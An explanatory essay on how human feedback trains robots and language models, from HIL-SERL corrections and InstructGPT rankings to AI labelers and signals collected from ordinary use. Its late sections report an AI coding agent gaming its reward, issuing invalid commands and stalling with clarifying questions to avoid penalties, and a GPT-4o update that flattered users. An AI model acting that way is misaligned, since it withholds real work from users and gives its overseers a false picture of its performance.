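Imitation methods assume that a teacher who takes over will do better than the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with eight people who had experience steering robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL, producing about 40,000 steps of human control. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the human's and the robot's actions.

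The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The researchers also calculated

suboptimality = steps to the goal after the chosen action / steps to the goal after the best action

The average was 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from the goal, a typical correction would leave it about 63 steps away. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

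These figures may understate how well people did. The reference policy might grasp an object from the left while a person prefers the right, and the person's movement would count as a detour even if it was good. The participants also saw the robot only through two camera views. Still, by the same measure, people gave noticeably better demonstrations than corrections, which suggests that taking over midway is harder than starting from the beginning.

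The study also examined when people step in. Simulated teachers often intervene as soon as the robot chooses a bad action, but real people tended to wait until progress had stalled. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress over the last k steps as

progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

where V is the reference policy's estimate of the return still to come. They then built a simulated teacher that is more likely to intervene when progress falls below a threshold. It caught 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for one that reacted to bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. When the researchers used it to compare six learning methods, it ranked them in the same order as tests with four real people had.

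Correcting a humanoid robot is harder still, since the operator controls the whole body and both hands. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, describes skilled operators who, after taking over, hesitate, pull back a hand or spend time adjusting to the robot's posture. When the researchers trained a policy to imitate such corrections with HG-DAgger, it did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone and often hesitated in the same way.

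### Learning from the takeover itself

A person's decision to take over may be informative even if their correction is unreliable. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person steps in. The robot learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers, and the person's actions don't have to be close to optimal. With a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the action just before the takeover has a return of −1, the one before it −0.9 and the one before that −0.81.

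This puts most of the blame on the last action. But if people wait for progress to stall before intervening, the real mistake may have come much earlier. Delayed key presses caused the same credit assignment problem for TAMER. In the *Q-OIL* tests with real people, RLIF also failed to learn within the limited number of steps.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison. The person has rejected the robot's action and chosen another in the same situation, so training moves the policy towards the human action and away from the rejected one. The strength of this push is

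β = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(human action) − Q(robot's current action))))

β is 0.88 when the human action is worth 2 more than what the robot would now do, and 0.12 when it is worth 2 less. The robot can therefore rely less on old corrections as its own actions improve, if its value estimates are right. Mo and colleagues tested this on tasks such as pressing a bell, where an operator steered the arm to approach from above. Without the comparisons, the robot tended to take a faster sideways route that could tip the bell over.

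Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a small bonus for human actions, to encourage it to explore what the person tried. In ordinary Q-learning this bonus would spread backwards. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the mistake just before a takeover could gain 0.45 in value, so the robot would learn to get into trouble. They prevent this by keeping two sets of estimates and setting the target for the one that guides the policy to

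target = reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next state, next action)

Q_task contains no bonuses, so the bonus applies only to the human action. It also appears less often in the training data as takeovers become rarer. When two robot arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, this method succeeded half the time after 17 takeovers, while the best rival method never succeeded, despite 36.

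Robot companies have applied similar ideas to general-purpose models. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, introduced π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. A value model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and a program labels each stretch of behaviour as better or worse than expected. The policy learns from both kinds of behaviour with their labels, and is then given the "better" label when the robot runs. Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, and roughly halved failures.

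RECAP treats human corrections as good by default, which *ROVE* argues is risky for humanoids. *ROVE* divides each takeover into an adjustment period and a recovery period. The robot loses 1 point at each step and another 500 at the end of the adjustment period. If recovery takes 100 steps, the return is about −100 from the start of the recovery but about −600 from just before it. The program therefore scores the operator's early fumbling low and the successful recovery high. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. *ROVE* also had a higher average success rate than RECAP in these tests, though they covered only two tasks.

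### Automating the operator

Liu et al.'s AutoSERL replaces live takeovers with a single recorded demonstration. When the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the recorded path, software guides it back to within 5 millimetres. If it gets stuck near the target object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of these interventions, the guidance switches off permanently. In a drawer-opening task, leaving the guidance on eventually made the policy worse.

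Across six tasks, AutoSERL took a total of 154 minutes to reach 50 successes out of 50, compared with 237 minutes for HIL-SERL. It was slower on only one task, by two minutes. The robot also became faster than the demonstration it learned from, completing a plug insertion in 54 steps when the demonstration took 99.

With AutoSERL, people still had to mark each success by hand and choose two recovery points for every task. The method also works poorly when attempts can fail in many different ways. In the *UniIntervene++* experiments, AutoSERL averaged 74% success, and people controlled the robot for 14% of steps. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring.

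*UniIntervene++*, which cut human control to under 1% of steps, can handle this failure because it offers more kinds of help. At each decision point, a scheduler leaves control with the policy, guides the arm towards a demonstrated path, or runs a program based on the steps of the task. The scheduler learns which choice works best and regularly lets the policy run unaided to test whether it has improved. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

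The robot still needed help for 56% of steps on average, about as often as with HIL-SERL, but software supplied nearly all of it. When the researchers removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Each new task therefore needs a program that already encodes roughly how to do it, and a vision system that can locate the objects. The intervention rate doesn't count the work of preparing the program and the vision system.

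Both systems automate only the takeovers. Depending on the task, someone may still have to record demonstrations, define success, put objects back and stay within reach in case of an accident.

### Recording demonstrations as a job

HIL-SERL can work with 20 demonstrations because it learns one narrow task at a time. General-purpose robot models start from much larger collections of recordings, and robot companies employ people to make them.

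*ROVE* shows what this work involved in 2026. One person supervises the humanoid and pauses it when a failure seems likely. A second person, the operator, wears a virtual reality headset and motion-capture equipment and copies the robot's posture as closely as possible. The supervisor then hands over control, and the operator finishes the task by moving their own body and hands while software translates the movements for the robot. An hour of recording therefore takes two hours of human labour, and some of the footage shows the operator getting used to the robot.

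More demonstrations improved the policy, but policies trained only on demonstrations rarely learned to recover from failure. The researchers therefore added videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which require no robot and no second person. The videos helped the value model recognise a half-erased whiteboard as unfinished. But they contain no robot movements, so operators still had to demonstrate how to control the robot's joints.

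## Ranking written answers: InstructGPT and the language models after it

Companies that train language models also pay people for demonstrations, but most of the labels they buy are judgments of a model's written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this practice with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from an existing model called GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page. When the researchers asked both models in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

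ChatGPT made the method famous later that year. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a large industry that now sells this kind of training as a service.

### The three stages

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a labelling company. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised harmful answers. Most of the prompts (the requests given to the model) came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote the first prompts, because people rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3.

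| Stage | What the contractors did | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Written examples | Wrote the answer the model should give | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | Ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each prompt | 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, since the reward model scored the answers | 31,000 |

The first stage is behaviour cloning with text instead of robot movements. In the second, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as the experiments with video clips. In the third, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

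As a precaution against over-optimisation, the researchers subtracted the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, here the one that came out of the first stage:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

If β is 0.05 and training has made an answer 20 times as probable, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is 0.15. If the answer has become a million times as probable, the penalty is 0.69, so a small gain in score is not worth a large change in the model.

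A factor of a million is realistic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, used the same penalty and the same β. The logarithm for its largest model averaged 14, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2 million. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a summary of 40 tokens, making each token 1.4 times as likely produces a factor of roughly this size.

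The third stage also made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French and answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text prediction into the training, which worked better than increasing the penalty.

### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so 33,000 rankings contain between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons. A contractor who ranks nine answers has to read only those nine, whereas judging the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers.

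The 36 comparisons are not independent, though. A contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. In a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate yes-or-no answers could convey.

One mistake in a ranking can also make several pairs wrong. If the contractor overlooks a factual error and puts the worst of nine answers first, all eight pairs that include that answer are wrong.

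Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. Each answer then turned up in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training answers that did not carry over to new ones. They solved it by treating each ranking as one unit:

loss for one ranking = average over its pairs of −log P(the contractor's choice)

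Every ranking now counts once, whether it contains 6 pairs or 36. The method also takes less computation because the reward model processes each answer only once.

### What the rankings achieved

On new prompts, labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only facts from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

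The first and third stages of InstructGPT's training together took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the cost of collecting the data as a fraction of the expense of building GPT-3.

The labelers judging InstructGPT could have preferred it because it had learned their own tastes. The researchers therefore hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, and the first group's tastes did affect the model's answers. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspect that their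 instructions caused this hedging.

### When labelers disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that each pair has one right answer and that people make mistakes independently. Two labelers who are each right with probability p then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which comes to 72.6% when p is about 84%. On that assumption roughly one label in six is wrong, compared with 5% to 10% in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Some of these "mistakes" will be differences of taste, such as how much detail an answer should include, and no amount of care would remove them.

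In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least proficient labelers to about 85% for the easiest comparisons and most proficient labelers. The researchers themselves agreed with each other only 73% of the time, although this rose to about 95% when they discussed the summaries first.

One remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. With three labels per comparison, this raised labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if labelers and researchers all made mistakes independently. Under that assumption, even a labeler who was always right would agree with the researchers only about 83% of the time. But three labels take three times the work, and both OpenAI projects collected only one label for most comparisons.

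Spending the money on more comparisons instead improves the reward model slowly. Each doubling of the dataset raised the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model by about 1.1 percentage points. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 is three doublings, so the 56,000 extra labels added a little over three points.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and that labels given with low confidence were still worth keeping. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic kept a comparison only if the labeler's preference was stronger than the weakest available option, according to a policy quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers handle such data.

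### From 65,000 comparisons to 1.4 million

The summary project collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling. Three years later, Meta trained the chatbot version of Llama 2 on 1,418,091 comparisons of its own, about 22 times as many, plus public datasets. *Llama 2* (2023) explains why collecting all the comparisons at the start would not have been enough.

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. After some of these batches, it trained a better reward model and then a better chatbot, five versions in all. Each new version wrote different answers from the last. The old reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on these answers, another case of distribution shift, so Meta had labelers compare answers from the newest version before each further round of training. Each round took tens of thousands of labels.

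The later labels were also harder to give, because labelers had to record how much better the preferred answer was and, as the chatbot improved, saw more and more pairs that were nearly equal. Such pairs are also hard for a reward model to judge. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the labeler's choice in 81% of pairs where one answer was "significantly better", but in only 55% of those where it was "negligibly better" or the labeler was unsure. Meta trained the model to separate the two scores more when the labeler had recorded a stronger preference.

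Despite this, the reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 written examples, after finding that a few tens of thousands of good ones worked better than millions from outside sources. When researchers compared 180 of these examples with answers from the model trained on them, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. Meta then moved its labelling effort to comparisons, because people can still choose between two answers when the model writes as well as they do.

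### Longer answers take longer to judge

Comparing two written answers takes a teacher longer than comparing two short clips, because the answers have to be read. The summaries in the 2020 project averaged 35 tokens, while Llama 2's answers averaged 234 and came in conversations of about four turns. Assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading only the two latest answers takes almost a minute and a half. For 1.4 million comparisons, that is about 35,000 hours, or 17 people working full time for a year, not counting the time spent writing prompts or deciding between answers.

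The summaries were short, but labelers also had to read the original post, which averaged 336 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, because this exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

Checking answers for accuracy also takes time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators used a search engine to check facts and had a language model run any code. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gave people an easier task, deciding only whether short TikTok comments were hateful.

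| What the teacher judges | Time per label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two clips of one to two seconds | 3 to 5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues' average |
| One TikTok comment | About 19 seconds | 26 paid hours for 5,000 comments, including trial runs |
| Two summaries of a Reddit post | At least 111 seconds | 2,000 hours, the least that "thousands" can mean, for 64,832 comparisons |
| Two chatbot answers, with checks | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Range given by Liu and colleagues |

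The price of a label has risen along with the time it takes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues' labels cost about 0.7 cents each. Lambert's book gives a 2026 price of $1 or more per human preference label, and sometimes over $10 per prompt.

Comparisons that require expertise take longer to make, and the people who can make them earn more per hour. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge. That works while most customers want stories and brainstorming, but a company that wants its model to improve at medicine or advanced mathematics needs labels on the prompts such contractors would skip. If a specialist earned $60 an hour and spent ten minutes checking two proofs, the comparison would cost $10, about 1,400 times the price of a label in 2017.

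### Feedback from AI models

The obvious way to avoid this human effort is to have another language model judge the answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model uses it to decide which of two answers is better. These choices then train a reward model, as human choices would.

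Four works give prices for both kinds of label: *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), *HRLAIF* (2024), the TikTok study and Lambert's book.

| Source | What the price covers | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | One comparison | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | All the pairs from nine answers to one prompt | About ¥150 | ¥0.32 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Classifying one comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
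| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | One preference label, in 2026 | $1 or more | Under $0.01 |

AI labels were between 11 and several hundred times cheaper than human labels. The true gap may differ because the estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* leaves out the cost of training human annotators and setting up the AI labeler, and the price of human labels in *HRLAIF* covers three people judging each pair.

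Cheaper AI labels have worked as well as human labels on some tasks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews experiments in which people showed no statistically significant preference between models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback, for summaries and for helpful conversation. Combining the two brought no extra benefit in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where people preferred the model trained on both to its starting point 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human feedback alone.

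*HRLAIF* found that its AI labeler, GPT-3.5, was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts, where an answer can be wrong, than on open questions. Models trained on such labels became more harmless but sometimes less correct. Having the AI judge maths and multiple-choice answers in several steps raised its overall accuracy by 9.75%. AI judges have become far more capable since then, so these error rates are out of date.

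A lasting difference between human and AI judges is the kind of error they make. Human labels are noisy, but different people's mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. An AI judge makes the same mistakes consistently, so buying more labels from it cannot correct them. If it slightly favours long answers, that bias will persist however many comparisons it makes, and the trained model will learn to be long-winded. According to a statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

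### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI judge is right about most pairs, people need to look only at the others. The difficulty is to find those without checking everything. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), used a reward model to search for the judge's mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following written criteria.
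2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair they calculate the gap, which is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected.
3. A program sorts the pairs by gap. It trusts GPT-4o's label where the gap is large and positive. Where the gap is strongly negative, it reverses the label without asking anybody.
4. People label some of the pairs that come next, where the gap is low but less extreme.
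5. The researchers train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

Sorting works because a reward model learns the pattern that most of its training labels follow. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chose a summary with an invented detail. The reward model has learned to score accurate summaries higher, so it ranks the rejected summary above the chosen one, and the negative gap reveals the labeling error.

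Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and on the Reddit summaries. With human labels for 6% of the conversations, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the labels to train language models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with those of the starting model:

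| Source of the labels | Preferred to the starting model, conversations | Preferred to the starting model, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs mattered, since the same number of human labels helped little when the pairs were picked at random. After five rounds of the process without any human labels, accuracy was still close to where it had started.

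The saving of 93% or 94% is less certain, because the experiment collected no new human labels. Whenever the method needed one, a program looked it up in the existing dataset. Xu and colleagues had also cleaned those datasets beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that contradicted its prediction, which was 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. The "human" labels were therefore more consistent than real ones, and producing them required a complete set of human labels. Real labelers, who disagree with each other on about a quarter of pairs, would give noisier corrections, especially on difficult pairs.

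Difficult pairs probably take longer to judge. If each one took three times as long as an average pair, labelling the 6% of the data made up of difficult pairs would take 18% of the time needed to label all of it.

Liu and colleagues paid fewer than 20 human annotators $0.10 to $0.70 per pair over about nine months. The researchers started with 40 million pairs, most of them from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking. People worked only on the first million or so. In each of eight rounds, the researchers tested their current reward model on pairs that people had verified, then fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool. They fetched 8 for each verified pair the model got wrong. For each one it got right, they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This comes to 4 pairs when p is 60% and 1 when p is 95%.

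Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using people's labels for similar pairs as examples. The remaining pairs went through automatic checks alone. One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model, including some nearly nine times its size, on seven benchmarks. Experiments that removed parts of the procedure showed that the human labels were important, even though they covered a tiny share of the data.

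### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a judge, because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert's book treats it as a standard part of building a language model, alongside training on written examples and human preferences. Preferences now mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

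This changes what people spend their time on. A correct solution written once can be used to score every attempt at that problem, and it stays valid as the model changes, whereas Meta had to add new comparisons for every new version of its model. But someone has to supply the problems, solutions and tests, and a faulty test rewards faulty answers. Anthropic's struggle to repair flawed training environments in 2026 is an example of how this work can accumulate.

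Many tasks have no correct answer to check against, and Liu and colleagues point out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. A program cannot test a condolence letter, for example, by running it as it would run code.

### Critiques and grading criteria

For tasks like these, people can provide more information with each label by explaining their judgment. A comparison conveys at most one bit and leaves out the reason for the choice. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to use written criticism directly. A person comments on the model's answer, the model writes several revisions, and a program picks the one that best incorporates the comment. The researchers then train the model on the chosen revisions so that it learns to write improved answers without needing the comments.

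A model can use written criticism only if it understands it. In a 2022 test that asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. Models now follow far more complicated instructions, so written feedback is more useful than it was then.

A critique applies to one answer. Grading criteria, often called a rubric, apply to every answer to a prompt. For a question about a medicine, a doctor might require that the answer state the maximum dose, mention a dangerous interaction and advise the patient when to seek help. An AI judge then checks each requirement, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

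reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

If the criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that omits only the advice about seeking help, which has a weight of 1, scores 5/6, or 0.83. Stiennon and colleagues had already given their labelers rubrics for rating summaries that described what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7. A machine can now apply the criteria, so a person doesn't have to read the answers. Lambert's book therefore classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback written for a particular prompt.

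Like answer keys, rubrics can score answers that did not exist when the expert wrote them, but they are slow to write. If a doctor spent half an hour on each, rubrics for 10,000 prompts would take 5,000 hours. The criteria can also be incomplete. If they don't require clear wording, a model trained on them may learn to mention a dangerous drug interaction in a sentence that no patient would understand.

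In Liu and colleagues' project, a language model wrote guidelines for judging each pair of answers. For the pairs that people verified, annotators corrected the guidelines before using them. Editing a draft should take less time than writing one from scratch, but an annotator may accept a plausible criterion that an expert would not have chosen.

### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI and Meta published detailed figures for InstructGPT and Llama 2, including the number of prompts and how often labelers agreed. Much less information is available about recent models. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that both list broad categories, including synthetic data and data from users or human evaluators, but neither identifies any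 individual dataset.

These documents suggest that people still contribute to training, but they don't give the number of labels, the hours or the pay. Lambert's prices show what a label costs in 2026. To estimate a laboratory's total human effort, one would also need to know how many labels it buys and how much time its experts spend on rubrics, solutions and tests, which aren't counted as labels.

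## Feedback from ordinary use: Cobot, Cursor and ChatGPT

Paid labelers judge answers they have no use for, so a company has to pay for every minute. People who use a product judge it all the time, for instance by accepting a suggestion, pressing a thumbs-up or rephrasing a question that the system misunderstood. If a program learns from these reactions, each label takes a second or less and requires no extra watching time, because the user was watching anyway. Researchers have tried this since at least 2000.

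### A chat room trains Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world, founded in 1990, where people talk in virtual rooms and type actions such as hugging one another. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that joined the conversation in LambdaMOO's busiest room, which usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call or staying silent.

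Anyone in the room could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted a hug as weaker approval and a spank as weaker disapproval. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that people had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them, so this feedback was a by-product of ordinary use. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, which kept one enthusiastic trainer from deciding its behavior for everybody.

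Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 3,171 of them, about one in 20, drew a reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users. Of these, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, while 15 responded at least 50 times, including "User M", who responded 594 times. Those 15 people must have supplied at least 41% of the feedback.

Cobot learned the preferences of its most active trainers. Its policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, whereas random choice would have picked them 22% of the time. Most users gave too little feedback to show a clear preference, and Cobot's policies for them stayed close to random.

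The average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action they enjoyed at first could later annoy them. The other is that satisfied users stopped responding. User M and another dedicated trainer both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned their preferences. The researchers take this as strong evidence for the second explanation, but bored users also give less feedback, so counting rewards cannot distinguish satisfaction from boredom.

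Users also had to put up with Cobot's mistakes while it learned. Some complained that it added to the noise in the room. The researchers limited how often it could act, which made it less irritating but also reduced the number of actions it could learn from.

### Cursor and the Tab key

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has far more users than LambdaMOO had and gets a reaction to every suggestion it shows. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

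The company wanted the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be wrong, because bad suggestions interrupt people's work. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example in which the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
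| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model should not show it. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

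The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to about 54.

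Like Meta with Llama 2, Cursor needs fresh feedback on each new version of its model. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. At 400 million requests a day, it handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

Pressing Tab shows only that a suggestion looked right at the time. The programmer may delete the code a minute later or find a bug in it the next day. Cursor uses slower signals for Composer, its coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a comparative test on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer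 dissatisfied follow-up messages. These improvements are small for so much data. The reward is noisy, and the researchers say they need large batches to see any progress.

Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

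Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for an agent to cheat undetected in a live product than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work does not get done. This is true only if the reward reflects the users' annoyance. With the clarifying questions it evidently did not, and the company found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Collecting the labels took no extra work, but engineers still had to watch what the agent learned from them.

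### Thumbs-up and flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

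An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is

reward = primary score + w × user score

where w is the weight on user feedback. A frank answer has a primary score of 0.8 and a user score of 0.4, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00, although the primary score still favours frankness by as much as before.

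The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the trial could miss flattery for much the same reason as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

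Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic, and that managers preferred it because users came back more often.

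After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would test for flattery before each release, let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics looked good, and give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Most of these remedies bring paid human judgment back into the process.

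### One heart per thousand messages

OpenAI did not say how many users press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Meta has published figures for a similar signal, a heart that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The training data contained 100,000 messages with hearts, and at that rate it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many.

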